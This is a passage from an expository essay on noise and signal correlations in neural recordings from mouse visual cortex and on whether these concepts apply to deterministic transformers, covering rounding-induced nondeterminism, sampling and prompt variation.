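Here ρₙ is the noise correlation and ρₛ the signal correlation. Both a and β depend on how reliable the cells are, and neither exceeds 1. If both correlations are positive, noise correlation reduces information when it is below βρₛ and increases it when it is above. With β = 1 and a signal correlation of 0.25, a noise correlation of 0.1 would reduce information, and one of 0.4 would increase it. Positive noise correlation makes the sum of the two responses noisier but their difference more precise, and above the threshold the gain in the difference outweighs the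 loss in the sum. More reliable cells have a smaller β, so a weaker noise correlation is enough to increase information.

This comparison holds each cell's own noise fixed while the correlation increases, which makes the joint response less variable. This reduced variability alone might explain the benefit, so Mahuas and colleagues repeated the calculation with the joint variability held fixed. Strong correlations still helped, but the threshold rose to 2ρₛ/(1 + ρₛ²), which is 0.47 instead of 0.25 in the example.

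In their simulations of two neurons, even information-limiting correlations increased mutual information once they were strong enough, although they always reduced Fisher information. The average responses trace a curved path as the stimulus changes, so strong noise along one part of the path can point away from the rest. Fisher information does not capture this effect because it depends only on the path's local direction. For similarly tuned neurons, noise correlations as weak as the average of 0.06 that Rumyantsev and colleagues found in mice would usually be too weak to increase mutual information, unless the neurons were very reliable. The benefit is therefore more likely where noise correlations are strong, as they are between neighbouring retinal cells of the same type.

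In a model of a large population, Mahuas and colleagues found that the benefit of noise correlations also depends on which features of an image matter. Positive noise correlations between neighbours concentrate the noise in broad patterns, in which the activity of many neurons rises and falls together, and leave less of it in fine patterns. The population then encodes fine details more accurately and large features less accurately. In natural images, neighbouring cells receive similar input over wide areas, so large features are already well encoded and the lost accuracy matters little.

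## The view that noise correlations reveal wiring and functional groups in the brain

Many neuroscientists treat noise correlations as evidence about how a population of neurons is organised. The experimenter holds the stimulus fixed, so the stimulus cannot explain why two neurons fire more than usual on the same trials. Something inside the brain must link them. One neuron may drive the other, directly or through intermediate neurons. Both may receive input from the same source, or a state such as alertness may raise and lower the activity of both. Tuning alone cannot reveal such links, because two unconnected neurons can prefer the same angle when each receives similar signals from the eye by a separate route.

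*Robust Representation and Nonlinear Spectral Integration of Harmonic Stacks* (2026), for example, uses noise correlation as a proxy for the connections among neurons in the mouse auditory cortex. Functional connectivity is a statistical dependence between neurons' activity, whether or not the neurons are joined by a synapse (a junction through which one neuron acts on another). Yu and colleagues argue that noise correlations complement anatomy because these correlations reflect the pathways active during normal vision, including indirect ones.

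Proponents of this view hold that two neurons with a high noise correlation are more likely to be connected by a synapse. They also hold that such neurons belong to a population that handles the same kind of information, even if no synapse connects them.

### Noise correlations within and across tuning classes

Yu and colleagues tested the claim about groups on 17,990 neurons and 1,037,701 pairs from their 24 mice. The neurons were in the primary visual cortex and four higher visual areas, and the researchers filmed two to four areas at once through a microscope. They first sorted the neurons by tuning alone. To do this, they compressed each neuron's average responses to the 72 gratings and fitted a mixture model, which treats the neurons as draws from several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. A statistical criterion that penalises extra clouds favoured 65, which became the tuning classes.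 The researchers then arranged these by hand into six broader groups according to the stripe width and flicker rate that the neurons preferred.

Noise correlations were higher between neurons of the same class, both within an area and across areas. Yu and colleagues counted the pairs whose noise correlation was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the shuffled values. About 10–20% of pairs from the same group passed this threshold, compared with 5% of pairs from different groups. High values were even more common among pairs from the same class, so the finer division into classes matched the noise correlations better than the division into groups. Yu and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex broadcasts separate channels of information across areas and avoids mixing them.

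The figures show a clear tendency, but "separate channels" overstates it. If the shuffled values follow a normal distribution, about 0.6% of pairs would pass the threshold by chance, so links between groups are about eight times as common as chance predicts. They may even outnumber links within groups. With six groups of equal size, about one pair in six would come from the same group. If 15% of those pairs and 5% of the others passed the threshold, only three in eight strong links would be within a group.

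Tuning also leaves most of the variation in noise correlation across pairs unexplained. Signal correlation was the best single predictor, but it explained only about 10% of the variance for pairs within an area and 5% for pairs in different areas. The overlap of the neurons' receptive fields (the parts of the visual field to which they respond) explained about 6% and 3%, respectively. Together with firing rate and distance, these factors explained about 20% and 10%.

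Measurement error is only part of the reason. The 53% of variance shared between random halves of the trials corresponds to a correlation of about 0.73. The standard formula for combining two halves then gives about 84% as the repeatable share of variance in the full estimates. Most of the repeatable variation between pairs must therefore have causes other than tuning, distance or firing rate. Supporters of the view can treat this variation as information that tuning does not provide, but its causes remain unidentified.

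Too little noise remains in the averages that define the classes to make the argument circular. The stimulus accounted for about 30% of single-trial variance, which leaves up to 70% for noise, and each grating appeared about 15 times. For two neurons with unrelated tuning and a noise correlation of 0.1, the remaining noise would create an apparent signal correlation of only about 0.01.

In separate sessions, Yu and colleagues compared noise correlations during gratings with those during films shot by moving a camera through a mouse's home cage. Across pairs of neurons, the two sets of noise correlations had a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.02 in shuffled data. The two sets of signal correlations had a correlation of only 0.08. Noise correlations during gratings explained 5.3% of the variance in noise correlations during films, signal correlations during the films explained 4%, and the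 two together explained 8%. The combined figure is close to the sum of the separate ones, so noise correlations carry some lasting information about a pair that its tuning to the film does not.

Still, a correlation of 0.22 leaves about 95% of the variance unexplained, so Yu and colleagues overstate the similarity when they describe noise correlations as "remarkably similar across stimuli". *Stimulus type shapes the topology of cellular functional networks*, another study of the mouse visual cortex, emphasises how the network changes with the kind of stimulus.

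### Comparisons with anatomy

To test whether noise correlations reveal wiring, researchers have to measure activity and synapses in the same neurons. Ko, Hofer and colleagues (2011) did this in 16 mice in *Functional specificity of local synaptic connections in neocortical networks*. They imaged neurons in the primary visual cortex while the anaesthetised animals viewed gratings and natural films. They then cut the tissue into slices, found the same neurons again, and inserted electrodes into up to four neighbouring neurons at a time. They made one neuron fire and took a response in another within about two milliseconds as a sign of a direct connection. They found 43 connections out of a possible 222.

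Neurons with similar tuning were much more likely to be connected. Among pairs with a signal correlation above 0.15 during the films, 13 of 26 possible connections existed, compared with 5 of 44 among pairs with a correlation below 0.05. Neurons that preferred similar angles connected about twice as often as neurons that preferred nearly perpendicular ones.

The probability of a connection also rose with noise correlation (P = 0.011), but this result comes from only 12 pairs. Ko and colleagues imaged the brain one thin layer at a time, and noise correlations can be computed only between neurons recorded simultaneously. Signal correlations can also be computed between neurons recorded at different times, as long as the animal saw the same film. The direct evidence linking noise correlations to synapses is therefore much weaker than the evidence linking tuning to synapses.

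A far larger anatomical dataset has strengthened the evidence on tuning. In the MICrONS project, described in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025), researchers imaged the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse and then imaged the same cubic millimetre of tissue with electron microscopes. Software reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used these data to study 148 neurons whose output fibres people had checked by hand, and 4,811 of the neurons that received their synapses.

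Two neurons can form a synapse only where the output fibre of one passes close to the input branches of the other. Ding and colleagues therefore compared connected pairs with unconnected pairs whose fibre and branches came within five micrometres of each other. The connected pairs had higher signal correlations. This held within the primary visual cortex, within higher visual areas, and for connections in either direction between them. Connected neurons with more similar responses also had larger synapses, but the correlation was only 0.032, so similarity explained about 0.1% of the variation in synapse size.

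Ding and colleagues also found evidence of groups: neurons that received input from the same cell resembled one another more than their individual resemblance to that cell would explain. This arrangement would also produce noise correlations, since similarly tuned neurons would share the fluctuations of their common source. To test whether the wiring matters for a computation, they trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images. After training, units with higher signal correlations were more likely to have strong connections. Removing those connections reduced accuracy more than removing random ones of the same strength.

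These comparisons, in both the mouse and the artificial network, used signal correlations, which are measured between conditions. They confirm that neurons with similar tuning tend to connect, even across areas, but do not test whether noise correlation predicts a synapse once tuning is known.

### Stimulating single neurons

One neuron can act on another through a synapse, but its total effect also depends on every indirect path between them. Chettih and Harvey (2019), in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, measured this total effect in awake mice. They made selected neurons in the primary visual cortex sensitive to light, then used a laser to add about six spikes to one neuron at a time while the mouse viewed faint gratings. They compared each neighbour's response with its response in control trials, in which they aimed the laser at a spot without a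 light-sensitive neuron. They call the difference, relative to the neighbour's trial-to-trial variability, the influence of the first neuron on the second. They stimulated 518 neurons and measured the influence in 153,689 pairs.

The average influence was slightly negative. Neurons less than 70 micrometres away tended to become more active, while suppression was strongest at about 110 micrometres. Chettih and Harvey then used a regression on 64,485 pairs to separate the roles of distance, signal correlation and noise correlation. Influence was more positive between nearby neurons with higher noise correlations, but noise correlation made little difference between distant neurons. Higher signal correlations were associated with more negative influence at all distances.

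These opposite effects are good evidence that noise correlations provide information that tuning does not. Signal and noise correlations tended to rise together across pairs, but noise correlation predicted excitation when tuning was held constant, and similar tuning predicted suppression when noise correlation was held constant. Chettih and Harvey suggest that noise correlations partly reflect local influence between nearby neurons, and may reflect shared input from elsewhere when neurons are far apart.

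Inhibitory neurons may explain how a neuron can suppress similarly tuned neurons even though Ko and colleagues found that such neurons preferentially excite each other. In *Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex*, Znamenskiy, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that individual inhibitory cells strongly suppress the neurons that strongly excite them and share their visual preferences. A spike can therefore excite a similar neuron through a direct synapse and suppress it through an inhibitory cell, and the suppression can be stronger. Among the few most strongly correlated pairs, however, Chettih and Harvey found that similar tuning predicted excitation.

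The result also depends on how many neurons the experimenter stimulates. In *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, researchers stimulated about ten neurons at once and found much less suppression of similarly tuned neurons. They point out that most cortical synapses are weak, so adding spikes to one neuron may have a different effect from activating ten. The overall effect also depended on whether the ten neurons were close together or spread out.

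The influence of one neuron on another is very hard to measure, even with a laser. In Chettih and Harvey's data, the typical influence was only 2.1% of a neuron's trial-to-trial variability. They stimulated each neuron 150 to 200 times, but estimate they would have needed about 2,500 repeats for the signal in a single pair to equal the noise. Their conclusions, like those of Yu and colleagues, hold for averages over thousands of pairs.

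### Arousal, movement and the task

When a mouse becomes more alert, many of its neurons change their activity together, whether or not they are connected. Masquelier (2013), in *Neural variability, or lack thereof*, argues that most of what neuroscientists call noise comes from such uncontrolled internal variables, including attention, arousal and expectation. Random events in individual synapses should be largely independent between neurons, so they cannot easily explain noise that neurons share. Attention reduces shared variability. Similarly, Horrocks, Rodrigues and Saleem (2024), in *Flexible neural population dynamics govern the speed and stability of sensory encoding*, cite several studies in which noise correlations in the mouse visual cortex fell when the animals were running or highly aroused, even though the wiring does not change when a mouse starts to run.

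A shared state can even make similarly tuned neurons look like a connected group. Suppose that alertness multiplies every neuron's firing rate by the same factor, which varies from trial to trial around an average of 1. *Interpretation of correlated neural variability from models of feed-forward and recurrent circuits* gives the resulting covariance of two neurons as

noise covariance = r₁ · r₂ · V

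where r₁ and r₂ are their average counts for the current stimulus and V is the variance of the factor. Let the factor have a standard deviation of 10%, so that V = 0.01. Suppose that each neuron fires 10 spikes for its preferred grating and 1 for another, with additional independent noise whose variance equals the average count. If both neurons prefer the same grating, their covariance is 1 for that grating and 0.01 for the other. If they prefer different gratings, it is 0.1 for both. Pooling the residuals across the two gratings gives a noise correlation of 0.08 for the similarly tuned pair and 0.02 for the other. No synapse, direct or indirect, joins any of these neurons.

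Yu and colleagues reply that pupil measurements explained only 3.5% of single-trial variance, about a tenth of what the stimulus explained. They also found that noise correlations remained more stable across stimuli than signal correlations after they subtracted the variance explained by pupil measurements. Their finding that noise correlations during gratings help to predict those during films also counts against the simplest version of the shared-factor account. In that version, one factor multiplies every neuron's rate equally, so noise correlations during a film would depend only on the neurons' responses to that film.

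But 3.5% is small only compared with the effect of the stimulus. If noise makes up 70% of the variance, 3.5% of the total is 5% of the noise. A single shared factor of that size, acting on two neurons in the same direction, would give them a noise correlation of 0.05, about four times the average that Yu and colleagues measured within areas. The average effect of arousal would be smaller, because arousal has several components, which can push two neurons in opposite directions. Some neurons may also be more sensitive to arousal than others, and these differences could persist across stimuli.

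Movement poses a similar problem. Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) found that activity in mouse visual cortex reflects what the animal is doing, even without a visual stimulus. Yu and colleagues cite a finding that arousal and facial movements explained 21% of the variance in spontaneous activity. They point out that their own mice were sitting quietly, and that an association with facial movements does not prove causation.

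They also simulated 100 randomly connected neurons to see what could keep noise correlations stable when the stimulus changed. When input from the stimulus was about ten times as strong as input from elsewhere in the brain, only networks whose neurons acted on one another reproduced the stability found in mice. When input from elsewhere in the brain was much stronger, it could produce the stability without these interactions. The argument that wiring explains the stability therefore depends on this input being weak, and pupil measurements can capture only part of it.

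When an animal performs a task, some of that input comes from areas involved in the decision. *Feedback determines the structure of correlated variability in primary visual cortex* (Bondy, Haefner and Cumming, 2018) compared noise correlations in monkeys performing different orientation tasks. The pattern of correlations changed systematically with the task, and the researchers could not identify any part that stayed fixed. A single input whose targets depended on the task could explain the changes. The mice in Yu and colleagues' experiment had no task, so the two findings are compatible. Together they suggest that a group of neurons with shared noise may be temporary, existing because the animal is using those neurons for a particular judgement. Such a group would be real, but a map of synapses would not reveal its boundaries.

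### Common input and indirect connections

Unrecorded neurons can also create noise correlations. Suppose an unrecorded neuron A excites both B and C, so that each receives half of A's fluctuations plus its own independent noise. If A's fluctuations and the independent noise all have a variance of 1, then B and C each have a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and a covariance of 0.25. Their noise correlation is 0.2, although they are not connected. Now suppose B also inhibits C with a strength of 0.2. This adds −0.2 × 1.25 = −0.25 to the covariance, so the noise correlation becomes zero even though B now acts directly on C.

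Connected neurons may therefore lack a noise correlation, and unconnected neurons may have one. The distance between neurons can help indicate which source dominates, because nearby neurons are more likely to share inputs. In *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* (2014), noise correlations depended on this distance but signal correlations did not. The researchers suggest that noise correlations reflect broad fluctuations in the input to a neighbourhood, while tuning depends on more specific and reliable connections.

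For the claim about groups, common input is not necessarily a problem. If B and C receive the same signals, they may well take part in the same computation. But common input does weaken the case for discrete groups. Pernice and da Silveira modelled a network in which a matrix B describes the total effect of each neuron's input on every other neuron, through all direct and indirect paths. If u is the average input for a given stimulus and D contains the independent noise of each neuron, then

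average response = B u

noise covariance = B D Bᵀ

The same matrix shapes both signal and noise correlations, so two neurons that collect similar inputs through the network will respond to similar stimuli and share noise. Pernice and da Silveira chose the entries of B at random, without dividing the neurons into groups, and their model still reproduced the relation between signal and noise correlations in recordings from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised mice. A positive relation between the two is therefore evidence that shared pathways shape both, but it is not enough to show that the cortex consists of separate modules.

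An analyst who has recorded all the relevant neurons can try to remove indirect effects. If neuron A excites B and B excites C, A and C will be correlated, but a regression that predicts C from both A and B gives A a weight of zero. Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete (2020) showed that such corrections can fail even with unlimited data from every neuron in a circuit. These methods must assume a model of how neurons respond to their inputs, and no model matches real neurons exactly. In strongly recurrent circuits, where neurons act on one another through many loops, this mismatch leads the methods to infer connections between highly correlated neurons that are not connected.

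This result undermines attempts to draw a wiring diagram from noise correlations alone, but not Yu and colleagues' comparison of tuning classes, which does not try to identify individual synapses. Stimulation avoids the problem because the experimenter decides which neuron fires. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* used stimulation across areas, activating groups of neurons in one visual area and finding neurons that responded in other areas, up to millimetres away. The same method could test whether the pairs with high noise correlations across areas influence one another.

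### The same dispute in brain imaging

Researchers who scan human brains also use correlated activity to find groups, but they measure patches of tissue instead of single neurons. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which changes with the activity of nearby neurons. Researchers usually correlate the signals of two brain areas over time and assign areas with high correlations to the same network. This measure, called functional connectivity, is a total correlation because they do not subtract the average response to the stimulus.

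Meschke, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues (2023), in *Model connectivity*, raise two objections to this method. First, breathing, heartbeat and head movements affect many areas at once, so areas can be correlated without sharing any information. This distortion varies across the brain because some areas give a weaker signal than others. Second, even when the correlation does come from neurons, it does not show what the network does.

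Their alternative, model connectivity, compares what brain areas respond to. Eleven people listened to stories in a scanner, and the researchers used data from nine of these people to find the networks. They fitted a model at each of 20,484 points on the brain's surface to predict activity from the meanings of the words, accounting separately for features of the sound. They then grouped points whose models had similar weights. This method is closer to a signal correlation than to a noise correlation, since it leaves out any shared activity that the features cannot predict.

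To compare the two methods, Meschke and colleagues left out one participant at a time, averaged the other participants' model weights within each network, and used the averages to predict the left-out participant's brain activity. With 12 networks from model connectivity, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.13 with the measured activity. The correlation reached only about 0.07 with networks from ordinary functional connectivity, regardless of how many networks the researchers used, and about 0.06 with ungrouped points.

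Model connectivity is clearly better at finding areas that respond to similar meanings. But the test is biased towards it, because the same word-based models were used to define its networks and to score the results. Areas could work together on attention or memory during a story and still score badly. The comparison also doesn't show whether the correlations that remain after subtracting the response to the story contain useful information. In brain scans, much of that remainder comes from the body and the scanner. The case for studying it is better in recordings of single neurons, where more of it comes from the neurons themselves.

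### Inferences about groups and about wires

The evidence supports using noise correlations to compare groups of neurons. On average, similarly tuned neurons share more noise than others, even when they are in different areas, and averages over thousands of pairs are reliable. Noise correlations also provide some information that tuning does not, since they partly persist across stimuli and predict the effects of stimulation on nearby neurons. But the groups overlap considerably, and their membership may depend on the task and the state of the animal. To show that a group reflects more than similar tuning or a common response to arousal, researchers need to control for both.

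The evidence that noise correlations reveal individual connections is much weaker. A high noise correlation does not show that a synapse exists or which neuron acts on the other, and a correlation of zero does not rule out a connection. Signal correlation has far better anatomical evidence behind it, but even it does not show whether a particular pair is connected. Among the most similar neurons that Ko and colleagues tested, half of the possible connections were missing.

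The MICrONS data allow a better test of whether noise correlations predict synapses. The mouse saw each of six film clips ten times per scan, so researchers can calculate noise correlations between neurons recorded at the same time. Ten repeats are too few to estimate the correlation for any one pair reliably. But across thousands of pairs, they could be enough to show whether connected neurons share more noise than unconnected neurons with the same tuning and the same opportunity to form a synapse.

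## The view that a deterministic transformer has only signal

A transformer with fixed weights should return the same activations whenever it receives the same prompt. On one view, it therefore has signal correlations but no noise correlations.

### The argument

Let x be the full prompt, meaning every token that the model has received, and let a₁(x) and a₂(x) be the activations of two units. Treat each distinct prompt as a condition. The first unit's average over repeats of a prompt is then simply a₁(x), and its deviation from that average is zero on every repeat. The same is true of the second unit. The within-condition covariance is zero for every prompt, so the law of total covariance becomes

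Cov(a₁, a₂) = Cov(m₁, m₂) + 0

On this view, every correlation across prompts is a signal correlation. Repeats of a prompt produce identical activations, so shuffling them changes nothing, and the noise correlation is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. Linear Fisher information has no finite value because, without noise, an exact readout can distinguish any two prompts whose activations differ at all. The argument assumes that nobody deliberately adds randomness, as developers do when they train with dropout, which silences random units.

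Supporters of this view can add that they do not need noise correlations to infer wiring indirectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe neural networks as deterministic functions with known weights, in which researchers can measure activations exactly and intervene at any point. The first advantage over neuroscience listed in Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) is that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like. Chettih and Harvey would have needed thousands of repeats to measure one mouse neuron's influence on another. Measuring one unit's influence on another in a transformer takes only two forward passes, one normal and one with the first unit changed. The difference in the second unit's activation is the exact effect of that change for that prompt.

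Knowing each part of a network exactly is not enough to explain the whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that understanding neural networks remains elusive despite this access. Correlations might still usefully summarize how the parts work together, even if nobody needs them to find the connections.

### Correlations in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a deterministic system whose design is fully understood. They simulated the 3,510 transistors in the processor of an early Atari games console while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each switch from off to on as a spike.

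"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" took 64 transistors with close to average activity and recorded which of them spiked together during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs had little or no correlation, yet the number of transistors that spiked together was very different from what independent transistors would produce. Weak correlations can cause this difference because they add up. With a correlation of just 0.05 between every pair, the summed activity of 64 units has about four times the variance of 64 independent units.

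These were total correlations, computed over time within one run. A second run of the simulation would have produced the same spikes, so there was no noise correlation to measure. The chip is therefore an example of a system with a rich correlation structure and no noise.

Brain recordings show the same combination of weak pairwise and strong global correlations, and neuroscientists often treat it as a clue to how neurons interact. In the chip, it revealed nothing about how the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and adds two numbers. Other methods did only slightly better. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some of these tracked the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. A method that infers influence from timing found some real connections between parts of the chip but missed others. When they disabled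 transistors one at a time, they found 186 whose loss stopped only one of the three games from starting, although no transistor is specialised for a game.

These failures support the preference for looking directly at the mechanism. But Jonas and Kording also had the processor's complete wiring diagram, and an automated analysis of it did not explain the processor either. Researchers who can see every connection therefore still need a good summary.

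The result may also not carry over to transformers. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, points out that engineers design a chip in separate layers, so its transistors need not have any particular relation to the game it runs. Training gradually adjusts all of a network's weights to improve one final result, which may tie its units more closely to the outside world. The essay offers this as a guess, and its evidence comes mainly from interventions and the tuning of single units. Although correlations failed to reveal function in the chip, they may still reveal it in a trained network.

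### Variation from rounding

In practice, the same prompt can produce slightly different activations, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The result depends on the order of the additions, and a transformer adds thousands of products to compute a single activation.

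In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the variation mainly to how servers batch requests. A server processes several users' requests together, and its graphics processor (GPU) divides up sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user cannot control. Many engineers had instead blamed the GPU's many cores, which may finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. But a typical forward pass adds numbers in a fixed order if the whole computation is the same, and 1,000 repeats of one matrix multiplication gave results identical to the last bit. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the small numerical differences from batching pass from layer to layer and can eventually change the output.

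Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which the model gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and "New York City" in eight. When the researchers forced the GPU to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, fixing the order increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

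Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect inside three models with 4 to 8 billion weights by changing the batch size while keeping the prompt fixed. The result depended strongly on the number format. The second column below gives the number of binary digits each format uses for significant digits. The third shows how far the vector at the last prompt token typically moved in Llama-3.1-8B, relative to its length. The last two show how often the chosen tokens differed, and they cover all three models except in float16, where one model did not work.

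| Format | Stored digits | Change in vector | Different first token | Different 20th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 1.3% | 2.1% | 25% |
| float16 | 10 | 0.17% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| float32 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Other studies found similar differences between formats. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One model that reasons at length gave answers that varied across these settings for over 90% of a set of mathematics problems in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32. Its accuracy on 30 harder problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the settings in bfloat16. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, kept the hardware fixed and compared bfloat16 with float16. Depending on the model and test, 49–100% of prompts produced different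 outputs in the two formats.

Such small errors can change the text because the two most probable tokens are sometimes almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices made with and without batching. Only 62 changed, and in all 62 the top two tokens' scores had been within 0.05 of each other.

Rounding can make activations vary even when the prompt is fixed, so "the full input" has to include the batch, the hardware and the software too. If the analyst fixes all of these, the variation disappears and the argument holds. If the analyst fixes only the prompt, the within-condition covariance may be slightly above zero. A 1% change in a vector has only a ten-thousandth of the vector's squared length, whereas noise made up as much as 70% of single-trial variance in the mice Yu and colleagues studied. The comparison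 is rough because squared length, unlike variance, also includes the vector's average over prompts.

### Whether rounding errors have a useful structure

Several findings suggest that the structure of rounding errors reflects the arithmetic more than what the model has learned. Even such tiny variation could be worth studying if it revealed which units work together. It might do so in principle, since an error in one layer passes through the weights into the next, much as independent noise spreads through the network of Pernice and da Silveira.

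Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe the errors as the result of a small set of arithmetic paths, so they are not random draws. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 prompts gave exactly the same error statistics. With prompts of 512 tokens, batching had no effect at any size they tried. With 384 tokens, it had no effect for batches of 32 but changed the gap between the top two scores in about 54% of cases for batches of 8 or 16. A covariance computed from such errors would depend on the batch sizes and prompt lengths the researcher chose.

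The errors also tend to be largest where the activations vary most. Khatri ranked the main directions of variation across prompts, and ranking them by rounding error gave nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.88). Rounding should produce this pattern, because the gaps between the numbers a computer can represent are wider for larger numbers. The noise covariance could therefore resemble the signal covariance without adding information about how units interact.

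Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, found that rounding can hide how sensitive a model is to very small disturbances. They changed the vectors that represent a prompt by amounts as small as 10⁻¹⁰. Such a change either vanished or set off rounding differences that cascaded through the layers. With exact arithmetic, the model would amplify a change in its most sensitive direction about 615 times and hardly respond to one in its least sensitive direction. Yet the smallest change that affected the final vector was about the same size in both directions. Averaging 100 slightly different passes removed most of the rounding noise and recovered an amplification of about 600 times.

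Khatri, by contrast, found that rounding differences between batch sizes grew by only about 1% per layer. The two results are consistent if a tiny disturbance grows rapidly until it reaches the size of ordinary rounding errors and then levels off.

Yashwanth (2025) makes the most direct claim that floating-point noise has structure, in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*. He multiplied random matrices 10,000 times, alone and in a batch, and computed the covariance of the differences between the two results across 1,024 outputs. Covariances between different outputs made up 9% of the total absolute covariance in bfloat16 and 47% in float16, and he concluded that the errors are strongly correlated.

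However, independent errors would give an even higher share. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with variance v. With 10,000 trials, the estimated covariance of two outputs would still differ from zero by about 0.008v on average. The absolute values of each output's 1,023 covariances would add up to about 8v, compared with its own variance of v, so the share would be about 89% without any true correlation. The measured shares are therefore not evidence of correlation. They may be lower than 89% because many errors were exactly zero.

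None of these studies measured noise correlations between individual units of a trained transformer, so those correlations could still have useful structure. But a researcher who can read the weights and disturb any unit by a chosen amount has little reason to look for that structure in rounding errors.

### Variation from sampling

A chatbot can also give different answers to the same prompt because it usually picks each token at random. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the probability of token i is proportional to

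exp(zᵢ / T)

where zᵢ is its score and T is a setting called the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, and no others are likely, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at a temperature of 0.5. A temperature of 0 means always picking the token with the highest score.

The random draw of a token happens after the forward pass has finished, so it cannot affect that pass's activations. The chosen token then becomes part of the input to the next pass. Suppose a prompt asks for an animal and the model picks "cat" or "dog" with equal probability. In the next pass, unit 1 has an activation of 3 after "cat" and 1 after "dog", and unit 2 has an activation of 2 after "cat" and 0 after "dog". Across repeated answers, the units have a covariance of 1 and a correlation of 1. Among the answers that begin with "cat", neither unit varies. The covariance comes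 entirely from the difference between two inputs, so it is a signal covariance if the condition is defined as the full text the model has received.

Khatri's data show how much the output of a probe depends on the generated text. He trained these small classifiers to read a property of the prompt from the activations, such as whether a film review is positive, and compared their outputs between runs with different batch sizes or number formats. At the 20th generated token, 12.9% of outputs changed if the generated texts had diverged, but only 0.15% if the tokens he had recorded were the same. Rounding caused these texts to diverge, since he always took the most probable token, but a randomly drawn token also changes the next input. A researcher can check that a sampled answer's activations depend on its text by saving the answer and feeding it back to the model, which will reproduce the activations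 apart from rounding.

Researchers can still reasonably call the variation between answers noise if they define the condition as the user's prompt alone, which is coarser than the full input. This variation differs from shared noise in a brain because researchers can read the words that caused it.

### What the argument leaves open

A transformer has no noise when its full input and method of computation are fixed. But this depends on treating every distinct input as its own condition, which neuroscientists cannot do. If Masquelier is right that uncontrolled internal variables cause most neural noise, fixing those variables would remove most of the noise from a brain too.

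A coarser condition, such as the meaning of a question, allows within-condition covariance even though every forward pass is deterministic. The same approach would work for the microprocessor. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from experiments isolating a single computation. A researcher could have the chip add many pairs of numbers, treat addition as the condition, and measure which transistors vary together within it. However, knowing that a system is deterministic doesn't help a researcher choose conditions that would make these covariances informative.

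## The view that variation across prompts can stand in for trials

In a prompt ensemble, different wordings of a question can take the place of trials. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) describes noise correlations as hard to study in artificial networks, because these networks normally lack noise and researchers would have to decide how to add it. Supporters of this approach reply that the input already varies enough.

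### Noise that arrives with the input

Neuroscience has a precedent for this approach. Yang and colleagues, in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, treat signal correlations and noise correlations as the two ends of a range, which depends on how many aspects of the stimulus stay fixed. Let s be the feature that matters for the task, such as the angle of an edge, and let n stand for the nuisance features, such as its position. At one end of the range, the experimenter fixes both s and n, so only internal noise remains. Between the two ends lies what Yang and colleagues call a nuisance correlation, for which the experimenter fixes s and lets n vary:

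internal noise correlation = Corr(r₁, r₂ | s, n)

nuisance correlation = Corr(f₁(s, n), f₂(s, n) | s)

Here r is the response on a single trial and f is the average response to one exact stimulus. In a transformer, f is the activation. The transformer's internal noise correlation is undefined, but its nuisance correlation can take any value from −1 to 1. If the condition is the meaning of a question, this nuisance correlation is the noise correlation.

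Some of the noise in a brain also arrives with the input. Kanitscheider, Coen Cagli and Pouget (2015), in *Origin of information-limiting noise correlations*, concluded that noise in the sense organs could have a major effect on the cortex in widely studied tasks. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, explain that neurons in the cortex receive their input from a smaller population, so they inherit its noise along with its signal. Two cortical neurons can then have a noise correlation even if neither adds any noise of its own. A deterministic circuit therefore produces correlated output when its input varies, as a transformer does when it receives fifty wordings of a question.

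The comparison works less well for other sources of neural noise. Alertness changes how a brain processes the same image, and a set of wordings has no equivalent. Errors in the eye are also small and random, whereas someone chooses the wordings, which can differ greatly.

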